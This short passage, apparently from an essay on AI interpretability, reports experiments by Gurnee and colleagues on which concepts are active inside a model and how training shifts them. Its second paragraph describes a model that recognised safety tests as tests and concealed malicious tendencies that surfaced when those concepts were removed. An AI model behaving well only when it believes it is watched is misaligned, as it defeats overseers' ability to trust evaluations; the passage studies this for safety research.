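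A training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides better evidence of control. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. So training can make a model behave more ethically by changing which concepts are active as it works.

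It is less clear how stable the resulting character is. The goal-drift experiments are only indirect evidence, because they tested goals given in a prompt, not values learned in training. More direct evidence comes from safety tests in which the J-space contained concepts such as "fake", a sign that the model had identified the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these concepts, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it otherwise concealed. A model that behaves well in every test may therefore behave differently in a situation it takes to be real.
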